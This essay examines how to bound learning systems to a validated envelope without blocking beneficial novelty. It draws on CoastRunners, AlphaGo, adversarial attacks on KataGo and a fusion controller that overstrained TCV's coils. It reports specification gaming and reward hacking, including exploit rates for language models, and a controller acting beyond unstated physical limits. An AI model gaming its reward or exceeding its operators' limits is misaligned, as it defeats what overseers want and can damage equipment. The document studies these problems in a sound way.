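# Bounding AI behavior to a validated envelope without forbidding beneficial novelty

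## What a validated envelope is and why unexpected solutions are hard to judge

AI systems that learn by trial and error often do things that nobody designed them to do. One response is to restrict a system to its *validated envelope*, the set of situations and actions for which there is evidence that it behaves acceptably. This prevents a good deal of harm, but it also rules out good solutions that nobody thought to test, and some of the most admired results in the field began as surprises of that sort. The problem is how to prevent the harm without also ruling out these solutions.

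A boat-racing game shows why unexpected solutions are hard to judge. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a system that OpenAI trained that year to play CoastRunners, where most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go together with finishing. Instead, the trained boat circled widely in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players but never finished the race.

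Nobody would call this a discovery about boat racing, but similar training has produced real discoveries in other games. The researchers could not have told from the score alone whether they had one.

### Agent, reward, policy and specification

This sort of trial-and-error training is usually called reinforcement learning, and the program that acts is called the *agent*. The agent receives a number, the *reward*, for its actions, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising results in machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking the mug.

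The *specification* is everything that defines success for the system. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. This broad sense is useful because someone who read only the scoring rule in CoastRunners would have missed the problem. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon.

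*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is behavior that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes a more formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward, which measures what the designer cares about. By that definition, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

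### What an envelope can bound

An envelope can limit the situations a system may enter. Automated driving has a well-developed version of this, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions a vehicle is designed to work in, such as certain roads, areas, weather and times of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation in advance. Testers therefore aim to cover the essential scenarios, which presumably leaves some gaps. The vehicle also doesn't fully control whether it stays inside its domain, since a sudden snowstorm can put it outside within minutes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety should include an acceptable response to being forced out of the domain at short notice.

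Limits on actions work differently. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agent operational envelope" for business software. It includes a permission boundary (the actions the agent is authorized to take), a domain scope (the subjects it may reason about), safety properties that must hold in every run, and regulatory constraints. The permission boundary seems the easiest to enforce while a system is running. Engineers can add a *safety gate*, a component that admits or refuses each proposed action before it takes effect.

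People can also leave the search free and limit only the results they accept. For example, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line gives the same verdict no matter how someone found the proof.

Limits on situations and actions would not have stopped the boat from circling, because the lagoon was part of the course and the steering commands were ordinary. A limit on results, such as rejecting any run that does not cross the finish line, would have worked, but only if somebody had thought to write it down. People can also describe the same envelope coarsely or finely. The boat stayed inside a coarse envelope throughout, since each turn was unremarkable, but it left a fine one, since nobody had examined an endless circle. A coarse envelope leaves more room for both good and bad surprises.

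### Untested does not mean harmful

A behavior can be good or bad whether it is inside or outside the envelope. An *unanticipated solution* is a way of doing the task, good or bad, that the designers did not foresee. *Beneficial novelty* is an unanticipated solution that achieves what people wanted without causing harm they would object to.

| | Good | Harmful or fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the envelope** | Ordinary success. Admitting it is correct. | The evidence missed something. Admitting it is a false acceptance. |
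| **Outside the envelope** | Beneficial novelty. Refusing it is a false rejection. | A hazard or an exploit. Refusing it is correct. |

A gate makes a *false acceptance* when it lets through a harmful or fake solution, and a *false rejection* when it refuses a good one. A gate that enforces the envelope exactly will make every error in the top right and bottom left cells.

"Outside the envelope" means only that there is no evidence yet. Car makers also have to distinguish the unknown from the hazardous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, because the system's specification or performance was inadequate. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous,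 known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and not hazardous. These areas don't match the table exactly, because all four lie within the vehicle's design domain. Even the declared domain therefore contains hazards, some of which nobody has found.

In the ISO scheme, the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). Showing that the unknown scenarios carry little risk takes statistical testing. Patel and colleagues describe the goal as reducing risk in the two hazardous areas, so the goal doesn't cover unknown scenarios that are harmless. This is reasonable for a car, because an unfamiliar but harmless street scene needs no action, but most of the value of a system meant to find new solutions lies in the harmless unknowns.

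Behavior inside the envelope can be bad because the tests sampled too little or because the evidence is out of date. Engineers often present such evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems that developers keep retraining and connecting to new tools. A company may not control when its supplier changes the underlying model. After such changes, the documented envelope describes a system that is no longer in use.

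The difficulty is sharper for open-ended systems, which keep generating new things without a fixed goal. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out that people commonly define AI safety as the absence of deviations from a specification, which fits badly when every output goes beyond what the specification anticipated. They propose estimating risk instead. The estimated risk of an output *A* is the expected value of its harm, *h*(*A*), given *M*ₜ, which is what an observer has learned by time *t*. The output passes if that risk is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails over time when one output passes but the risk of a later, more novel output from the same system exceeds ε, so a good record on early outputs may be weak evidence that later ones are safe.

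How cautious a gate should be depends on the stakes. Suppose *p* is the probability that an untested solution is good, *G* the gain from admitting a good one and *H* the harm from admitting a bad one. If refusing brings neither gain nor harm, admitting the solution is better on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*). If the harm is as large as the gain, *p* only has to exceed 50 percent, but if the harm is a hundred times the gain, *p* has to exceed about 99 percent. This suggests why a strict envelope can look sensible around heavy machinery and absurd around a board game. The formula is of limited use, though, because nobody knows *p* for a solution that nobody foresaw. An easy further test that updates the estimate of *p* before the decision may therefore help more than a more sophisticated decision rule.

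Developers of current language models look for both errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programming tasks in which automated judges checked whether passing solutions had exploited gaps in the tests. They also checked whether hidden tests required anything the task had not stated, because such tests would fail a sound solution.

### Why one search yields both discoveries and exploits

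Krakovna and colleagues describe a robotic stacking task whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent learned to flip it upside down, which also raises the bottom face. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flip.

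Krakovna and colleagues observe that the flip is a good sign to a researcher testing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to reach its objective. It is a failure only for someone who wants stacked blocks. They place the flip at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, at the other. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between" the solutions along it. That is perhaps too strong for the Lego task, where anyone watching can see that the red block is not on the blue one, but it holds better when a task is too hard for an observer to judge by looking.

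A search process tries variations and keeps those that raise the reward. Insights and loopholes can both raise it, and the process has no other information to tell them apart. Dharna and colleagues' general argument is that optimization does not account for human intent, so the capacity that finds new strategies in Go also finds loopholes like the lagoon. The difference between the two depends on how well the specification matches what people wanted, which may not be apparent from the behavior alone.

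If this is right, better algorithms will not remove the problem and could make it worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slight misspecification, while a weaker one would miss it and end up closer to the intended solution. Language models provide some evidence of this. On one benchmark, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a sibling model with further reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive only, because it covers a single model family and a single test protocol.

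Dharna and colleagues trace gaming to two sources. One is a flawed reward, as in CoastRunners, where the scoring rule rewarded the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which is given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every state has a fixed value and the reward for each step is the change in value from one state to the next. If later rewards aren't discounted, a boat that circles back to its starting state then earns no net shaping reward.

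The other source is an environment that leaves constraints unstated. People bring common sense and physical intuition to a task, and designers rely on this without noticing. In a hide-and-seek simulation that Dharna and colleagues recount, the playing area at first had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers did mean to reward staying hidden, so the fault was the missing boundary. The two sources overlap because the reward and the environment together define the task. Here the researchers changed both, walling in the area and adding a penalty for leaving it.

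Adding constraints can also exclude useful solutions, as another of these accounts shows. Simulations of a walking humanoid usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This rule saves computing time and makes learning easier, but it also rules out every way of moving close to the ground. When Batra and colleagues removed it, in a search for as many different gaits as possible, the robot fell over at once and learned to propel itself forward on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. This gait is a working solution if the goal is forward motion, but an exploit if the goal is walking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) had earlier gathered similar stories from programs that improve by mutation and selection, so the pattern does not seem to depend on one training method.

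Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, illustrate the dilemma with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including, potentially, better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the right arrangement between these extremes, which probably differs by field.

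Particular cases are therefore more useful than a general rule, and in each case it helps to establish who drew the boundary, on what evidence, which surprises passed, and what was lost. It is not always obvious who drew the boundary. For military AI agents, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers may have to specify a bounded mission and behavioral envelope. In CoastRunners, the researchers drew the boundary without quite meaning to when they adopted the game's score as the reward. Their evidence was an assumption that scoring well and finishing the race went together. The circling boat passed, and the loss was a misleading entry in an internal benchmark.

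## AlphaGo: a brilliant move and a blunder that looked alike

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind put no limit on AlphaGo's play beyond these rules. AlphaGo won four games to one. Professionals took one of its moves for a mistake but later admired it, while several other moves that looked like mistakes really were mistakes.

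### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes an earlier version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and used two neural networks to narrow the search.

The *policy network* proposes moves. The team trained it to predict expert players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and on new positions it picked the expert's move 57 percent of the time. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, the team first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. This stronger network then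 played itself, and the team trained the value network to predict the results from 30 million positions, each from a different game. An earlier attempt used complete human games, but the value network memorized their outcomes, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training set.

A tree search combines the two networks. The program simulates many continuations, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move *a* with the highest *Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is proportional to *P*(*a*)/(1 + *N*(*a*)). *Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, *P*(*a*) is the probability the policy network gives the move, and *N*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it. At the end of each simulation, the program evaluates the position it has reached by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the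 game. When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

Human habit therefore influences the search but doesn't determine its choice. A move that people rarely play starts with a small bonus, but if its first few evaluations are good, *Q* rises and the search returns to it. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with the human-imitating network in this role than with the stronger self-trained one. They presume this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, while the self-trained network concentrates on a single best one.

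### Move 37

In game 2, AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, project lead David Silver explains that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which by conventional standards gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Some players thought the operator, who placed the program's stones on the real board, must have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, recalls that the Go expert narrating the game paused, taken aback. The group then spent an hour or two trying to work out the plan behind the move.

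Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. If the search started from the same figure, a conventional move with a probability of one half would need about 5,000 tries before its bonus fell to the level of an untried Move 37. The search still chose Move 37, so the evaluations it found must have been good enough to make up for the move's small bonus.

Move 37 did not look decisive immediately. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances climbed through the second half of the game, which Lee resigned. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a stronger open-source program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This is good evidence that Move 37 was sound, but not for the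 common claim that it won the game.

A rule that allowed only moves a strong human might plausibly play would have ruled out AlphaGo's brilliant move. A training method called MONA, which lets a system learn only plans that an overseer can foresee to be good, would probably have ruled it out too.

### Game 4

Three days later, Lee was losing the match 3–0 when he played a surprising move of his own, move 78, in the middle of the board. Google gives it the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being played as Move 37. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, but none of its numbers revealed the mistake. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, first tweeted that the program "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of the value network. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that this output was around 70 percent at move 79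 and dived at move 87.

The search rule may explain why. During a simulation, the policy network also predicts the opponent's replies, and it had given Lee's move a very small probability, so the search had probably explored very little of what followed from it. If so, the same preference for human-like moves that the search had to override to choose Move 37 also left the program badly prepared for an unusual move by its opponent.

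After the estimate fell, AlphaGo's play became stranger. The British Go Association describes odd moves that seemed designed to test Lee and that lost points. This was probably partly because the reward counted only wins and losses, so a losing program had no reason to keep the margin small, and a move that worked only if the opponent blundered could look as good as any other. Techyes (2016) reported that the commentators wondered whether the baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work, as others had that week. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

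The experts had also misjudged Lee's move, this time by overrating it. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a top-ranked professional who had commentated on the game, went over it again that night and the next day and became convinced that the "brilliant" move 78 did not work. AlphaGo could have refuted it but didn't. Lee's winning move partly exploited a weakness in the program, although nobody would think of disallowing it.

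### What a reviewer could have known at the time

A reviewer with the power to veto AlphaGo's moves could have ruled out an operator's mistake at Move 37 in seconds, by comparing the stone on the board with the program's output. But the experts were baffled and the program's evaluation was favorable, and the same was true in game 4 for eight moves after the program's error. A reviewer who trusted the experts would therefore have vetoed Move 37, while relying on the program's evaluation would have let the blunder through.

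AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning is weak evidence that its move is good, because it uses the same evaluation to choose the move. An error in that evaluation therefore tends to produce both a bad move and a high estimate. Changes in the estimate over later moves are stronger evidence, but in game 4 the estimate fell sharply only after the blunder had already damaged AlphaGo's position.

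Game 5 produced an example that was harder to judge. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die. Fan, Gu and Zhou ask in *Game 5* whether this was another critical blunder. Fan Hui, the champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, studied the program's data and concluded that it was not confused as it had been in game 4, because its estimated win rate had barely changed. That inference seems too quick, since the win rate had not moved at first in game 4 either. Later play supports Fan better. The dead stones proved useful elsewhere on the board, and ten moves later AlphaGo's estimate had passed 70 percent. Fan still thought the exchange was a foolish choice for anyone looking for the best move, and believed that AlphaGo, which went on to win, might have missed a chance to settle the game there. Google's official summary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*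 (2016), also leaves open whether an early move in this game was a mistake or a creative new idea.

Some of this ambiguity comes from a difference in aims. Human players judge a move largely by the points it gains or loses, because they can count points. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning by half a point as much as winning by twenty. When AlphaGo is ahead, a safe move that gives up a few points is therefore correct by the standard it was trained on, even though human players consider it slack.

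The reviewer needed a second opinion from a player at least as strong as AlphaGo, and in 2016 there wasn't one. AlphaGo's earlier version had already won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Redmond's analysis of move 78 shows that a human expert could make some progress, but it took hours, which a reviewer wouldn't have during a match. By 2019, anyone could check move 37 with KataGo.

The reviewer could at least have known how often to expect problems in AlphaGo's play. Hsu (2020), summarizing an interview with Silver, writes that holes in its play appeared in roughly one game in five, and that Silver correctly predicted before the match that the program might lose a game this way. Communications of the ACM calls these holes "delusions", persistent gaps in the program's evaluation of a position. A known failure rate helps in deciding whether to play the match at all, but it helps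 much less in judging Move 37 because it doesn't indicate which strange move is the bad one.

### Why free search was acceptable in Go

DeepMind could accept this uncertainty. The rules of Go define which moves are legal, so a simple program can enforce them without judging whether a move is wise. The result of a finished game is equally clear, and winning was what the designers wanted, so the gap between score and purpose was small, unlike in CoastRunners.

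Mistakes also did little harm. The worst a bad move could do in a match was lose the game, so an untested move needed only better than even odds of being good, and AlphaGo's evaluations easily met that standard on average. Mistakes mattered even less in training, where the program played against itself and could learn as much from losses as from wins. It could try an absurd move millions of times and lose only computing time, whereas mistakes in a power plant or a hospital can do serious harm.

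A stricter boundary would have done more harm than good. If DeepMind had blocked every move that a human had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of playing, it would have blocked Move 37, a false rejection. The rule would not have corrected the overestimate in game 4, which came from how the program evaluated positions. It would also have kept AlphaGo close to the level of the people it imitated.

### What people learned from the programs

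Players changed how they play after Move 37, which they would not have done if it had been a lucky oddity. Silver describes how, during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned only from games against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of these in favor of its own, which top players now study.

The best measurement of this effect comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Using a superhuman program and about 58 billion simulated game patterns, they compared the winning chances after each move with those after the program's preferred move. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman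 programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in professional Go over the same years could have contributed. The scores also come from a Go program, so a player who memorizes the openings a program rates highly will score well almost automatically. This can still be a real improvement, since those openings do win games, but it leaves some doubt about how much the players came to understand.

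Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal representations for concepts, meaning directions in the network's activity that accompany particular kinds of plan. They kept only concepts that appeared absent from human play, based on a comparison with human games, and that were teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network played better on relevant positions after training on examples of the concept. Four top grandmasters solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then solved new ones. All four did better the second time. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of puzzle. Still,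 the teachability filter is useful for reviewing surprising solutions, because a fluke or a quirk of one network is unlikely to help another.

In poker, the good strategy resembled bad play. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown on Libratus, a program he helped create that defeated leading professionals in 2017. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot. Strong players had long ignored such "overbets" because weak players make them for no good reason. After losing to Libratus, the professionals said they would use them more, and overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

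People sometimes adopt only part of what a program finds. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy board game Diplomacy, learned from a program called Diplodocus to fight harder for easily defended regions when under attack. Zijlstra suspects that the program's all-or-nothing naval opening for Germany would improve an experienced player's average result, but still won't copy it because it could ruin a game that was otherwise going well.

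### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

Lee had found one weakness in AlphaGo by playing against it. Silver's team developed AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone, partly to remove such weaknesses. KataGo learned in broadly the same way and became far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. During training, the attacking program could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network, so it could learn how KataGo would play in positions that ordinary games never reach.

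Their first attack was specification gaming within Go. The attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while far ahead on the board, then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for territory where the attacker had left a few hopeless stones. Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Go's measure of winning is therefore exact only under a particular set of rules, and critics reasonably objected that the attack relied on a technicality.

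The second attack won by capturing stones, not on a technicality. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo kept rating its position as winning until the ring was almost impossible to save, much as AlphaGo had after move 78. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. More search helped, but KataGo still lost about 72 percent of games when it examined ten million positions per move. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training.

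The attacker did not play Go well by ordinary standards, but a human could learn its trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. KataGo's record against strong opponents was evidence of how well it handled the positions those opponents produce. Rings of this kind hardly ever occur in normal games or in self-play, so the record provided almost no evidence of how KataGo would handle them, even though the positions were all legal and KataGo was free to enter them.

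The ring attack was hard to fix even after people knew about it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual design. Some of these defenses stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three systems in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games respectively.

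Tseng and colleagues chose Go as a favorable setting for robustness because the programs are extremely strong on average and the task is narrow. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again versions of the ring attack. The networks had learned to recognize the examples they were trained on, but apparently had not learned the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

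## A fusion controller that used coils meant for another purpose

Mistakes are more serious in fusion than in Go, where the worst outcome is a lost game, because a bad command to a fusion machine can break expensive hardware. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, published a system that had learned to control the magnets of an experimental fusion machine in Lausanne. Its first working controller kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose. The physicists had not thought this possible, and they asked the team not to do it again.

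### How the controller learned

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnetic coils. It holds hydrogen heated into a plasma, a gas of charged particles that magnetic fields can push and confine. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only at hundreds of millions of degrees, according to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*. The plasma is unstable, and without constant correction it touches the wall, where it loses its heat and may damage the vessel.

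The Lausanne machine, called TCV, has 19 circuits for this job. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists two "ohmic" circuits, 16 coils on the inner and outer sides of the vessel, and one circuit inside the vessel that controls the plasma's vertical movement. The ohmic circuits drive an electric current through the plasma, and the 16 coils mainly position and shape it.

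Engineers traditionally begin by choosing which combination of coils will control each quantity, according to Tracey's (2023) talk *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They then calculate the coil currents in advance and tune a separate feedback loop for each quantity. The learned controller replaced all of this with one neural network, which read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sent a voltage command to each of the 19 circuits 10,000 times a second.

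The team could not train the controller on the real machine. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) reports that TCV can sustain plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool. The team therefore used a simulator. Tracey and colleagues needed about five hours to simulate one second, so they ran 1,000 copies in parallel. They added noise to the simulated sensors and varied properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, so that the controller would not depend on the simulator being exactly right.

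The reward depended mostly on how closely the simulated plasma matched a target current and a target outline, which was specified at 32 points. Another aim was to keep the currents in the ohmic coils stable. A training run ended after a fixed number of steps or when something went wrong. The Decoder reports that the controller also learned to stay within preset limits, such as a maximum coil current.

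The designers had thought about protecting the coils, but a cap on current does not fully limit the mechanical load. The force on a coil depends on its own current and on the magnetic field around it, which comes partly from the other coils, so two coils can each be within their current limits and still push hard against each other. Tracey describes the simulator as a solver for the plasma's magnetic equilibrium plus equations for the electrical circuits, and neither part represents supports that can bend or crack.

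### What happened on the machine

DeepMind's first working fusion controller kept the plasma stable for the full two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller of DeepMind described the case on the podcast TalkRL, and Dharna and colleagues include it in their collection. Riedmiller explained that someone designing a conventional controller would never have used the coils that way, because they would have known it was a bad idea mechanically. The DeepMind researchers did not know this, so they had not built that knowledge in.

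The EPFL physicists agreed that the controller had found a new control strategy. They asked the team not to use it in further experiments because they feared the strain would eventually break the machine. Riedmiller does not name the coils or quantify the strain, so it is hard to judge how close the machine came to damage. The wording suggests a danger that grows with repeated use more than one that would have been obvious from a single run.

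The strategy was new and it worked, but it does not count as beneficial novelty because the machine's owners objected to the harm it caused. The case is quite unlike the circling boat in CoastRunners, since everyone wanted a stable plasma. The reward described the plasma well enough, but the specification did not constrain how the controller treated the machine. This is the second source of gaming described earlier, an environment that leaves constraints unstated.

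Engineers had never needed to write this constraint down. In the traditional method, a person who knows that certain coils cannot take the load leaves them out at the first step. The learned controller had no such step. In Tracey's comparison of the two methods, the domain knowledge for the learned controller is in the simulator, so the designers "just define reward functions". If so, anything the engineers know but the simulator lacks will be missing from training.

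Riedmiller's team had also chosen not to start by imitating the existing controller, because they wanted theirs to learn with as little prior knowledge as possible. Imitation would probably have kept the new controller from using those coils, at least at first, but it would also have made a new strategy less likely.

A reviewer was in a better position here than at Move 37, because the physicists in Lausanne knew the decisive fact and could explain it. "This overloads the structure" is a claim about a specific harm, which an engineer can check.

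Running the controller on the real machine showed that the strategy was not an artifact of the simulator, but two seconds of stable plasma cannot reveal slow mechanical damage. The simulator calculates the current in every coil, so the team could have done an easier check first by comparing those currents with TCV's past experiments and looking for coils in an unusual role. This would have shown them which engineer to ask, though not whether the strategy was harmful.

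Blocking the strategy in advance would also have had a drawback. Riedmiller says the episode gave the physicists an interesting physical insight they had not had before. They could keep that insight without continuing to use the strategy, so a single run may well have been worth the strain even though routine use was not.

### Removing the coils or limiting the strain

The accounts of the repair differ slightly. Dharna and colleagues write that the team removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's *action space*, the set of commands it can give, and then retrained it successfully. Riedmiller recalls a constraint, "Do not use the coils in that way", after which training produced a different policy. The published system fits Riedmiller's version better, because it commanded all 19 of TCV's control coils. The team may have removed some coils and later restored them, or it may only have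 restricted how the controller used them.

Removing an action usually forbids more than preventing the harm requires. Let *u* be the currents in all the coils over a run, *s*(*u*) the greatest strain they cause anywhere in the machine, and *s*ₘₐₓ the most strain the engineers will accept. Removing the auxiliary coils from the controller's options keeps their current at zero throughout the run, whereas a strain limit requires only that *s*(*u*) ≤ *s*ₘₐₓ. If every controller that leaves those coils idle also keeps the strain within *s*ₘₐₓ, then the strain limit permits everything that removal permits, and the best reward available under it is at least as high. It could be higher if, say, gentle use of the auxiliary coils helps to hold an unusual plasma shape.

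That assumption may be false, which is another argument for the strain limit. A retrained controller could overload the machine by combining ordinary coils in a new way, and removing the auxiliary coils would not prevent this.

The argument for removal is that people can get it right immediately, without measurements or a model. A strain limit needs a mechanical model of the machine, a defensible value for *s*ₘₐₓ, and extra calculation at each step of an already slow simulator. If the danger comes from repeated loads, the limit must also account for accumulated damage. None of the controller's 92 inputs measures strain, although they include the coil currents, which might be enough to estimate the magnetic forces.

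Training makes an error in setting the limit more serious. If more strain brings more reward, the learning algorithm will push the controller up to the limit and keep it there. If the limit is set 20 percent too high, the trained controller will then tend to exceed the true limit by 20 percent, whereas a human engineer would probably have stayed well below both.

Removing the coils looks like the better choice for holding an ordinary plasma. Retraining worked, so the coils were not necessary for the task, and the team could hardly have used the real machine to find out how much strain was too much. Riedmiller recalls getting perhaps two or three more trials on the same day, then waiting another week. But permanent removal would suit TCV badly, since physicists use the machine to explore new plasma shapes. It would make sense to remove the coils at once and return them when somebody has calculated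 a strain limit. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two approaches, so it is unknown how much useful novelty a limit would have preserved.

One TCV controller does take the second approach, though it is not learned. *An ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm for the TCV tokamak* (2025) describes a controller that solves a constrained optimization problem during operation to keep the coil currents within their limits. It keeps the coils in use and changes only the commands. However, current is easier to limit than strain because the machine measures current directly.

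### A missing rule and an unnecessary one

The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues shows what can be lost through removal. After the researchers walled in the playing area, the two teams kept inventing strategies in turn. The hiders wedged blocks into the openings of a room and locked them in place, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The researchers had hoped to see this kind of tool use, though they rewarded the teams only for hiding or finding.

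The same reward then produced strategies that depended on faults in the simulated physics. Seekers dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle would pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

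Removing the boxes and ramps would have ended both tricks, but also the fort-building. A narrower rule, such as letting agents push themselves only while standing on the floor, should stop the surfing without preventing fort-building. As with strain, writing the narrower rule requires understanding why the trick works.

Box surfing would fail immediately with real boxes, so a physical test would distinguish it from fort building. The coil strategy had already passed such a test. Physical tests are good at exposing solutions that don't work in reality, but they can miss delayed harm from solutions that do.

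The humanoid that moved on its hips illustrates the opposite mistake, a limit that doesn't prevent any harm. The cutoff on torso height makes learning easier because training scores each action by the reward that follows it. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for wasted energy also count against the good steps. Ending the trial when the robot falls excludes those penalties.

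Batra and colleagues sorted the gaits they found by the proportion of time that each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a robot meant to walk could not reach zero, until the hip-sliding gait came close. Dharna and colleagues compare this gait to one from an earlier search, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground. The assumed limit had hidden a family of movements, though it was not based on any danger they posed.

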